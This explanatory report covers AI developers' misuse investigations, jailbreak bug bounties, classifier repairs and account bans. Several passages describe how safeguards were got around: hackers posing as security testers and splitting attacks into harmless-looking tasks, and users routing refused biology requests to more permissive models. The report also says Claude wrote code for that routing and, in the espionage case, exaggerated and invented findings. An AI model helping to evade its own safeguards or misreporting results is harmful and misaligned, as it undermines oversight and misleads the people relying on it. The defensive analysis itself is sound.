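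Evidence from outside the model can help investigators work out whether accounts belong to the same operation. OpenAI found text and images from one of the June clusters on X. The accounts posting them interacted with others that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data, and accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. OpenAI checked the other accounts quoting that post, and all of them appeared fake. It concluded that the two sets were probably one network. One account had also shared images from an older Chinese operation, but OpenAI judged this insufficient to connect the two campaigns conclusively, since propagandists can copy one another's images.

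Linking accounts to the same people does not show that they misused every account. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group in Russia that was building software for a swarm of attack drones, but eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work.

### Judging who is behind an operation

Investigators can be fairly sure which country an operation comes from and still not know who ordered it. OpenAI thought the operators of one June cluster probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The users in the other cluster wrote like people connected with China's public security system, but OpenAI could not identify their institution.

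Anthropic grades its claims in a similar way. It describes its attribution of the hotel WiFi attacks as "consistent with public reporting" linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian espionage group. This is weaker than a firm identification. It judged the drone builders to be freelancers rather than a state body. They claimed funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify this, and freelancers looking for customers have reason to exaggerate their connections.

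AI has also made an attack's sophistication, traditionally treated as a sign of state backing, a less useful clue for investigators. Anthropic found individuals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations and ran an automated search for unknown flaws in security products.

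How certain a company must be about a user's identity depends on what it plans to do. It can ban an account for breaking the rules without knowing the user's name, but police usually need a real identity, and publicly accusing a government requires even stronger evidence. Identifying the user also helps the company judge what a case shows about the thresholds in its safety framework. Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold concerns help to people with basic technical training, so a case involving professional virologists is weak evidence about that threshold and much better evidence about the one above it.

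### Estimating uplift

Anthropic assesses uplift by asking how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an actor's work. Investigators cannot observe what the actor would have done without the model, so they have to infer it from the actor's existing skills, the model's known abilities and the work the model did. Uplift is easiest to estimate when the model is weak, because a weak model could not have contributed much.

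For influence operations, OpenAI instead measures how far a campaign spreads, rating it from one to six on the Breakout Scale. The June operations were in Category One, meaning they stayed on one platform and showed no sign of reaching a wider audience. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported that OpenAI put October's Russian operation in Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level.

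Yet the Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. They did use it to make some fake leaked documents. But according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of what their front organisation published was original research by employees in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. An operation can therefore have a large impact even when the model contributes fairly little. A safety framework concerned with uplift needs to estimate the model's contribution as well as the overall damage.

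### Disrupting the operation

When Anthropic says it "disrupted" a weapons operation, it means it banned every account it could link to the actor. The actor keeps any accounts that Anthropic failed to link, along with anything already built.

The company also has to decide when to act. An immediate ban warns the operator while other accounts may still be undiscovered, but watching for longer allows more harm. Waiting is hard to justify when hackers are already inside other organisations' networks. If a user is slowly drafting a research plan, a few days of observation may add little risk and reveal the other accounts involved.

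Investigators' findings then go to the people who build the safeguards. Anthropic recently launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, and says it has used findings from its weapons cases to improve its safeguards. Google also used observations from several campaigns to improve its model safety systems, SecurityBrief US reported in September 2026.

Findings from these investigations can also show that a threat model is wrong, a problem that retraining a classifier will not fix. Anthropic's 2025 standard required the company to revise its account of how people might misuse a model, and real cases are one of the few sources of evidence for such revisions. The biological cases in Anthropic's latest report mainly show where the assumptions behind its classifiers fail.

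### Five biological cases

Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. All five cases involve working scientists who got around its regional restrictions and hid what they were doing. Anthropic does not allege that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, in part because it was uncertain about their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

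The blocked grant application concerned research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous, though similar work could also help vaccine developers. The classifier stopped every exchange connected with the request. Investigators found that the request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude through US infrastructure, using a zero data retention service that hid their conversations. The platform's developers hid their own work less carefully, building the platform with resold and fake accounts outside that service. This allowed Anthropic to learn that they had added a fallback to a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

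Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and within weeks development had resumed on consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. Claude wrote much of the code that sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit write-ups that emphasised how the changes weakened the virus.

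In this case the classifier worked better than the bans. It blocked the original request completely, whereas the bans interrupted the platform only briefly. But the fallback to another model limits what the block achieved, since a refusal by Claude doesn't protect anyone if the other model helps equally well.

The avian influenza case is better evidence for prevention. Over several weeks, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, which are among its weakest. Anthropic examined the exchanges and judged that the researcher had received mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

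This protection depends on the least guarded models remaining too weak to be dangerous. The researcher moved to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, and will presumably move again when it retires Haiku. If the next cheap model is considerably better at biology and has no stronger classifier, the same user will get more help without evading any new safeguards.

In the orthopoxvirus case, a reseller's customer used a strong model, Opus 5, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. Orthopoxviruses include the virus that causes smallpox. The account belonged to the reseller, whose more than a dozen customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The classifier did not block the application because it was explicitly about weakening a virus, although the knowledge could also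 help someone make one more dangerous.

The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. Anthropic's classifier is designed to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, so it let through most of this work, in which experts were developing new compounds. One researcher asked Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports for a national research programme. That might indicate a military purpose, but it could also be ordinary secrecy about unpublished work.

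Anthropic banned the toxin and venom researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken that rule, so the bans do not show whether the science itself was misuse. Anthropic concluded that classifiers cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work, and that only trusted access can make frontier biological capabilities safe to offer. It would combine trusted access with evidence about users' accounts and institutions, and retain enough data to identify misuse.

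In a separate search, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of Claude use that it linked to institutions of hostile states. It counted about 35 research projects, mostly ordinary civilian science, though some could do harm as well as good. So the five cases were not the only ones of possible concern, and an institution's name alone is a poor indicator of misuse. The count does not measure how common biological misuse is, because Anthropic searched only where it already suspected a link to these institutions and could not search conversations it had not kept.

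Several headlines credited Anthropic with blocking the misuse. That describes the original chikungunya request fairly well, but in the other four cases Claude helped before the bans. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, reports a different concern. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said it was uncomfortable for AI companies to be making value judgments for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight." The toxin cases support his point, since a private company had to decide whether to assist research that might produce either a painkiller or a poison.

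### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

The most disputed threat report is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes hacking by a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and identified it as Chinese and state-sponsored. According to the report, the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

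The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software then divided each attack into smaller technical tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. The hackers had to check Claude's results because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work.

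Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its sustained activity. It spent the next ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations where appropriate and working with the authorities. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it went unnoticed. At least some of the intrusions succeeded despite the monitoring.

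Security researchers challenged the report soon after it appeared. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont, who objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could.

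The complaint about missing indicators was justified, because without them other organisations could not search for the same intruders and independent researchers could not test the claim that China was responsible. Anthropic's September 2026 report does include indicators for several groups. Tentler's objection is weaker, since the false identities and divided tasks are an ordinary explanation for why Claude cooperated with the hackers.

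Later cases have largely settled the doubts about whether AI can run most of an attack. Anthropic found AI being used this way by every class of actor it investigated for its 2026 report. According to Google's November tracker, as quoted in *Google*, a story in The Hill (Mancini, 2026), attackers now use autonomous systems to examine software updates, work out which flaw each one repaired, and build an attack on machines that have not yet installed it. The estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work in the 2025 campaign is harder to check, because it comes from logs that only Anthropic holds.

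A 2026 case had a better outcome. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has not had time to fix. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google's early discovery may have prevented the attack.

Other attacks leave investigators much less time. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes another 2026 campaign that Google analysed, in which attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud resource and then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. A ten-day investigation may help future victims of such a campaign, but only an automatic block or a very quick human response could have helped the first ones.

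### Sharing with other companies and governments

One developer often sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that hostile users rarely use only one platform, and sometimes use different AI models at different stages of their work. Companies therefore send findings directly to those who can act on them. An AI company can look for the same user on its own service, an app store can remove a fraudulent app, and a victim can change stolen passwords.

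A shared account name may be worthless once the user registers again, as the operator of the biology platform did within days, but a description of how the platform routes its traffic will probably stay useful for longer. Indicators like these are easier to share than whole conversations, which may contain private information about customers or victims.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the largest AI companies, provides a more formal channel. Its members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025, and six companies have taken part in its first phase: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the kinds of information it covers:

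- Vulnerabilities in models and their safeguards, including jailbreaks.
- Threats to the models themselves, including the people behind them and their methods.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with CBRN weapons, help with cyberattacks, or autonomous operation.

A company that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its monitors, testing a model or planning for incidents. These limits help competitors exchange sensitive information without breaking antitrust law or giving away intellectual property. A good deal of misuse, such as propaganda campaigns and dating scams, does not fit the categories neatly, so companies may have to share those cases separately.

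Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, information about security flaws and improved safety procedures, according to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum reports that this has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures for how much they share or how quickly. Speed is critical because a banned user can switch to a rival's model the same day. The Forum plans to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership, which would help with users who move to a non-member's model.

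Sharing with governments is mostly informal. OpenAI informed the relevant authorities about both of its October cases, and Anthropic does so when it considers it appropriate. The Forum is still exploring how its channel might include governments. The Forum distinguishes this sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies a designated authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because the law requires it.

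The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. This is plausible, although the Forum's members also have an interest in keeping their reporting duties light. Near misses and early warnings are most likely to stay in voluntary channels.

### What threat reports can show

A single well-documented published case is enough to show that a particular kind of misuse is possible. The chikungunya case shows that a determined operator can return within days of a ban, and that someone can persuade Claude to help build a system for getting around its own refusals. Developers can also sometimes observe an operation while its members are still preparing it, before a social media company has any posts to examine.

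Threat reports include only cases that a company caught and chose to publish. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. It does not say how many operations it missed, so readers cannot work out the detection rate from the number of published cases. Ten cases could be nearly all the misuse on a service or a tiny fraction of it. If the next report contains twenty, misuse may have doubled, or investigators may have become better at finding it.

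A company's choice of cases may also reflect its interests. OpenAI devoted its June report to operations that had almost no audience but had criticised data centre construction and, in one network's case, OpenAI itself. The findings may be accurate, and a foreign campaign against AI infrastructure is a legitimate subject, but the report's focus on these operations does not show that they were among the most harmful misuses of ChatGPT at the time.

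A lack of reported misuse also doesn't prove that a model's safeguards work. Apart from one case of illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers), none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. Those safeguards may well be the reason, but Fable was available for only part of the period, and operators skilled enough to misuse a well-guarded model may also be better at avoiding detection.

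A company could roughly estimate how many operations it misses by comparing independent sources of leads. Suppose its classifiers uncover 40 operations in a year, outside tips uncover 20, and 8 appear in both groups. The classifiers have then caught 8 of the 20 operations that outsiders noticed, or 40%. If they catch the same share of all operations, the total is about 100. The two sources together found 52, so about 48 escaped both. The true number missed is probably higher, because an operation careful enough to avoid the classifiers is also likely to be harder for outsiders to notice.

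## Running bug bounties and repairing jailbreaks

Investigators usually start work after someone has misused a model. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to attack the safeguards and report what works, can warn the developer earlier. The warning is useful only if the developer can repair the weakness before a hostile user finds it.

### How a bounty works

Developers mostly run their biological and chemical weapons bounties by invitation. For its 2024 programme, Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, choosing them for their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) was for researchers with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that the company limited entry so that staff could respond to submissions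 promptly.

Participants try to make the model answer a fixed list of questions that it should refuse. Anthropic used questions that were safe to disclose, because the most realistic list would cover what a weapon maker needs to know, and giving it to hundreds of strangers could reveal which problems matter most. The choice of questions greatly affects the result. In 2024, more than 30 reports included a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four included one to the hardest.

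The top prize is for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on these because a novice cannot check the model's answers and so needs reliable, detailed help with nearly every step. In Anthropic's tests, one method has to work across the whole list of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had a narrower rule, under which a single prompt had to produce answers to all ten questions from a new chat without triggering moderation.

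At Anthropic, an AI model grades participants' answers. Researchers first collect answers from a version of the target model without safeguards and list the details those answers usually contain. The grader then counts how many of these details appear in a participant's answer. The answer passes if it scores at least half the average score of the answers produced without safeguards.

This pass mark is lenient. Instructions with half the details missing may be useless to a novice, and jailbreaks often make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly in normal use, but only 49% and 32% under two jailbreaks. The grader can also overrate an answer. Some of the best-scoring reports in 2024 gained points by being long, and Sharma and colleagues thought many of them were far less useful than their scores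 suggested. A pass is therefore less alarming than it sounds, and it is more reassuring when an attacker fails to reach even this mark.

Participants usually have to keep their work secret. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Secrecy keeps a working jailbreak from spreading before the developer repairs it. It also stops participants from telling outsiders that a safeguard failed or that the repair took months, so an auditor would have to ask the developer for the reports.

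### What the participants found

For the 2024 test, Anthropic offered early access to an unreleased safeguard and up to $15,000 for a report. About 183 active participants spent roughly 4,700 hours over two months and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports gave passing answers to more than six of the ten questions, but none did so for all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no participant answered more than six questions, even with all their reports combined. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total because rewards rose with the number of questions answered. The prototype safeguard refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so no company could have offered it to customers.

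In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public contest to get its model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The safeguards held for five days. In the last two days, four entrants got answers to all eight questions, one with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal and another with one it judged borderline universal. The four shared $55,000. Entrants could have each answer graded immediately, whereas a real weapon maker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the contest measured how long they would last without the repairs that the ASL-3 plan relies on.

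Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a bug bounty round on HackerOne until 18 May 2025, offering participants up to $25,000 for testing updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four days later, it moved them to a standing programme on Opus 4 itself, still invitation-only. Anthropic says it paid between $1,500 and $26,000 in this programme, with larger rewards for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and gave better answers. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media and other public forums.

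Cunningham and colleagues later published results for four designs of the classifier system, which appear below with the two earlier tests.

| Test or system | Effort | Universal jailbreaks found | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited test of the prototype, 2024 | About 4,700 hours | 0 | None found |
| Public contest, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours | 1 | 50 hours on average for the four entrants who answered everything |
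| Separate input and output guards | 695,000 queries | 4 | 27 hours on average |
| One guard reading question and answer together | 226,000 queries | 1 | 100 hours |
| Small model as screen, with a stronger model behind it | 569,000 queries | 0 | None found |
| Probe as screen, with a stronger model behind it | 198,000 queries, about 1,700 hours | 0 | None found |

Universal jailbreaks seem to have become rarer as the design improved. The comparison is rough because Anthropic changed the questions and the reward structure, and the 100-hour figure is one person's own estimate.

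OpenAI has published much less about its results. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) began the programme with a ten-level challenge on ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI started testing GPT-5 the same way that September. The GPT-5 round offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI cut the list to five questions and kept the $25,000 prize. *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), announced on 9 July, made the programme permanent, doubled the prize to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6, which became the only model in scope after 27 July. OpenAI did not say in that announcement how many people had entered the earlier rounds or whether anyone had won. It may have raised the prize because the safeguards had become harder to break, or because too few people were trying.

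### What an unclaimed prize proves

Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in the Anthropic system that used a small model for screening. Experts working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The prize had gone unclaimed because people able to win it were not competing or had not spent long enough.

Even a long search by capable people can miss a universal jailbreak. If participants needed an average of 580 hours to find one in Anthropic's newest system, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The published result, that none was found in that time, therefore does not quite rule out a 580-hour average. A hostile team of four, no more skilled than the average participant, could put in 580 hours in under four weeks.

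The reward may also be too low. Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who needs 50 hours to find a good universal jailbreak would earn $520 an hour from a $26,000 payment, but that figure applies only to winners. Averaged over all participants' hours, the 2024 test paid about $20 an hour and the public contest about $15. Some people compete for the challenge or the credit, but a professional who can earn more by testing ordinary software has little financial reason to join.

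Anthropic says one purpose of its standing bounty is to bring in jailbreaks that people would otherwise have sold or left unreported. The company would consider raising its rewards if it found that black-market buyers were paying more. It also thought it unlikely that an attacker could rely on a private jailbreak for long, because they would have to find it well before everyone else who was looking. This argument assumes that other people will find the same weakness. If a system has many weaknesses, bounty participants could report one after another without finding the one an attacker is using.

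Narrow rules can discourage reporting just as a low reward can. An attacker could get just as much help by using a different prompt for each question, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rules offered at most a smaller, discretionary award for reporting that method. Only the first universal jailbreak could win the full prize, so a second finder had less reason to report.

A developer can use a bounty to measure how well it detects attacks, even if nobody wins. Anthropic planned to run its offline monitors on the bounty traffic, where it knows that people are trying to break the safeguards. The share of successful jailbreaks that the monitors flag is an estimate of their recall, which is very hard to measure on ordinary traffic. The estimate is probably too high, because participants have permission to attack and so don't need to hide.

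### Government and internal testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), both government bodies, have tested Anthropic's classifiers before and after release. Anthropic gave them far more help than bounty participants get, including prototypes, versions of its models without safeguards, design documents, lists of known weaknesses and direct access to the classifiers' scores. At critical times the teams were in contact every day.

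Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several universal jailbreaks that the government testers found. One exposed such a basic weakness that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the individual fault. The testers had access to design documents and classifier scores, which ordinary criminals lack, so these findings do not show how long a criminal would need to find a jailbreak. They are more relevant to a well-resourced group that has stolen such information or worked it out over many months. Anthropic sees public bounties and specialist testing as complementary, because bounties produce many varied reports and specialist teams find subtler problems.

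Under its current policy, Anthropic also plans for its internal red team to outperform all its bounty participants combined once models can automate AI research. At that threshold, it recommends that developers be able to resist attacks even from teams backed by leading states. An internal red team can attack a safeguard before any outsider sees it, and the company does not have to outbid a black market for the flaws the team finds.

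The policy does not specify how to make the comparison. A simple count would favour whichever group reported more minor jailbreaks. A better test would give both groups the same system for the same period, then check how many of the outsiders' most serious findings the staff had missed. Anthropic could also meet the goal without its own team improving if the bounty lost its best participants.

### Repairing a jailbreak

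When a jailbreak report arrives, the developer first has to decide how urgent it is. Anthropic considers whether the jailbreak is already public, how many questions it works on and how much it degrades the answers. It also weighs the resources a repair would take and the effect on legitimate users.

For jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 and opened a HackerOne programme covering Fable 5. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021, would have been severe before other tools could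 detect the flaw. The same jailbreak would score 0 now that every scanner detects it. Reviewers can raise the calculated score if they think it understates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

The developer may have only one or two examples of a new attack, too few to train a classifier well. In a technique called jailbreak proliferation, it uses a language model to write many more examples that apply the same method to different harmful requests. Engineers then retrain the classifier on these examples and on harmless requests, so that it learns to recognise the method without treating every question on the subject as an attack.

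They then test whether the new classifier stops attacks that were not in its training data and whether it blocks more harmless requests than the old one. If it blocks too many, they can change its threshold or add harmless examples and retrain it. Finally, they have to install it everywhere the model runs, including on partners' clouds, because the jailbreak still works wherever the old classifier is still running.

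### How well the repairs work

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on GPT-4o and two smaller, openly available models. They gave each defence a few successful examples of each of six known jailbreak strategies. They then attacked the models with new examples of the same strategies and with altered versions that the defences had not been given, to imitate an attacker who adapts after a repair.

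Of the five defences they compared, retraining the guard that reads users' prompts worked best. Trained on one example of each strategy and about 1,000 generated variations, the guard cut the success rate of the original strategies more than 240-fold and that of altered versions more than 15-fold. Without the variations, it still let through 12% of attacks across both groups, compared with about 1.3% with them. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, partly because the researchers had trained the guard on the same kind of conversations they used to test it.

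The 15-fold figure is more useful to a developer, because attackers change their methods once a jailbreak stops working. An attacker needs about 15 times as many attempts, which is a serious obstacle for someone typing prompts by hand but a small one for someone with an automated system. The researchers had also chosen the altered versions in advance. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew how the repair method worked might design jailbreaks to exploit it. The researchers also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and thought rapid response might be inadequate where a single answer could cause substantial harm.

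Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from its 2024 red-teaming. It trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half, where the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic because the later prompts came from people trying to win money. But they were attacking the old system, so the test does not show how they would have responded to the repaired one.

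The repair also raised false refusals on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, or about one more refusal for every 28 questions. Anthropic thought more harmless biology examples could probably prevent this. Without them, a series of successful repairs could gradually make the model useless to biologists.

### How long repairs take

Anthropic's ASL-3 plan was to reinforce its classifiers within "days to weeks" of discovering a jailbreak, and it expected to be able to complete many repairs in 1 to 10 days. Making a new classifier took only 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could add days. Anthropic presumably spends most of the repair time understanding the report, choosing a response and releasing it safely.

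This schedule does not fit jailbreaks that reveal a fundamental weakness, for which Anthropic allowed weeks to months to develop a new kind of defence. The jailbreak that made it restructure its safeguards after the government tests was probably one of these. Someone could finish a 60-day weapons project before such a repair was ready, so the developer needs a temporary measure. The options Anthropic listed include a more expensive classifier and a filter for particular text patterns.

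Anthropic's figures of days, weeks and months were forecasts. To check them, an auditor would need a log of when each report arrived and when the repair took effect on every product.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives an unusually full timeline of a jailbreak and its repair. The US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, it imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. By the time the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

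The repair took at most 18 days from the order, which is within "days to weeks", and nobody could exploit the weakness while the model was offline. But this was an easy case in some respects. Anthropic already had a detailed report, was giving the problem exceptional attention, and judged the jailbreak minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. Even so, the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

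After this episode, Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to devastate a power grid, it promised to begin deploying preliminary defences as soon as it had confirmed the severity, but it set no deadline for completing the repair.

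## Banning accounts and verifying users

Fixing a jailbreak does not stop the person who used it. To do that, a developer has to act against their account or report them to the police. It can also verify users' identities before giving them access to a dangerous capability, which avoids some of the problems of banning them afterwards.

### From a warning to a ban

When Anthropic finds that someone has broken its rules, it may warn them, or suspend or end their access. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists narrower restrictions, such as stopping a user from sharing certain content. OpenAI considers the severity of the violation, any earlier violations and the law when it chooses a response. Neither company specifies how many violations lead to a ban.

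A warning needs the least evidence, because a user warned by mistake loses almost nothing. A single classifier flag may be enough. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026) describes a sequence for people who seek child sexual abuse material (CSAM): a warning, possibly a temporary suspension, and permanent removal if they persist. Warnings are less suitable for someone patiently building a weapon, because they reveal that the person's activity has been detected.

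Restricting an account requires somewhat more evidence, such as several flags on it. An identity check is one useful restriction. When Anthropic detects signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can require them to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. The check takes an honest customer a few minutes but is a serious obstacle for someone running a thousand fake accounts.

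Before banning a user, a company should be confident that the user broke a serious rule or kept breaking a lesser one. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company reviews cases of possible violence. Automated systems flag an account, and a trained reviewer then reads the conversation in context and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review or find a violation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

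Banning linked accounts requires evidence about who controls them, because accounts that share an internet address may belong to colleagues or flatmates. Anthropic tries to trace networks of resold accounts to one organisation so that it can act against all the accounts together.

Users banned by OpenAI can appeal, and the company reverses its decision if the appeal succeeds. It may tell users why it acted, and it may penalise people who misuse the complaints process. Users need to know why they were banned to contest the decision, but a full explanation would show hostile users how to avoid detection. A company could reasonably name the rule and the approximate dates without revealing which signal led it to the account.

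Providers sometimes ban accounts by mistake. In *Account Deactivated*, on OpenAI's forum, the user rvarella asked why the company was rejecting appeals after a reported bug, and a support reply confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts. Independent review could help, but the reviewers would need to read the conversations. According to the Appeals Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers disputes between users and social media platforms in the EU, platforms did not provide the content needed for independent review in the vast majority of account suspension cases.

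### What ban figures measure

Anthropic publishes its totals every six months. The figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a website that collects companies' disclosures about account restrictions.

| Anthropic's enforcement | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
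| Successful appeals as a share of all appeals | 3% | 11% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously, but it is impossible to tell which from the totals alone.

The number of successful appeals is also a poor estimate of wrongful bans, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. Anthropic itself judged at least 42,000 bans in early 2026 to be mistaken. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably far too high, since operators of fake accounts have little reason to appeal, but some innocent users surely gave up or opened another account.

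The ban total is even less informative about dangerous misuse. It combines violations of the usage policy, the terms of service and the rules on supported countries, so it counts a would-be weapon maker the same as a student using Claude from an unsupported country. A single operation can also account for thousands of bans. The total, like the number of cases in a threat report, can rise just because detection has improved.

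Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in early 2026. If one person can review 40 accounts a day, checking every ban would take nearly 1,600 people, so automated systems presumably make most of the decisions. A report would be more useful for the threats in the safety frameworks if it separated bans by reason, counted operations as well as accounts, and gave the time from the first harmful request to the ban.

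OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 620 government requests for user data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. These figures show how often governments approached OpenAI, not how often the company itself took action. Reports under the EU's Digital Services Act are also hard to compare because their scope is limited. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), for example, covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under that law, from May to December 2025.

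### When a company tells the police

Developers routinely report child sexual abuse material to a US clearing house. OpenAI sent it 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic sent 15,079. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploaded files against known material, which requires little judgement about the user's intent.

To judge whether someone will commit violence, OpenAI investigates the most serious cases in more depth and assesses the risk against structured criteria. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

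The best-known dispute over this test followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, in which eight people died. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. After human reviewers examined the account, the company banned it but did not contact the police. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by the law firm Edelson, roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to alert Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted investigators after the shooting.

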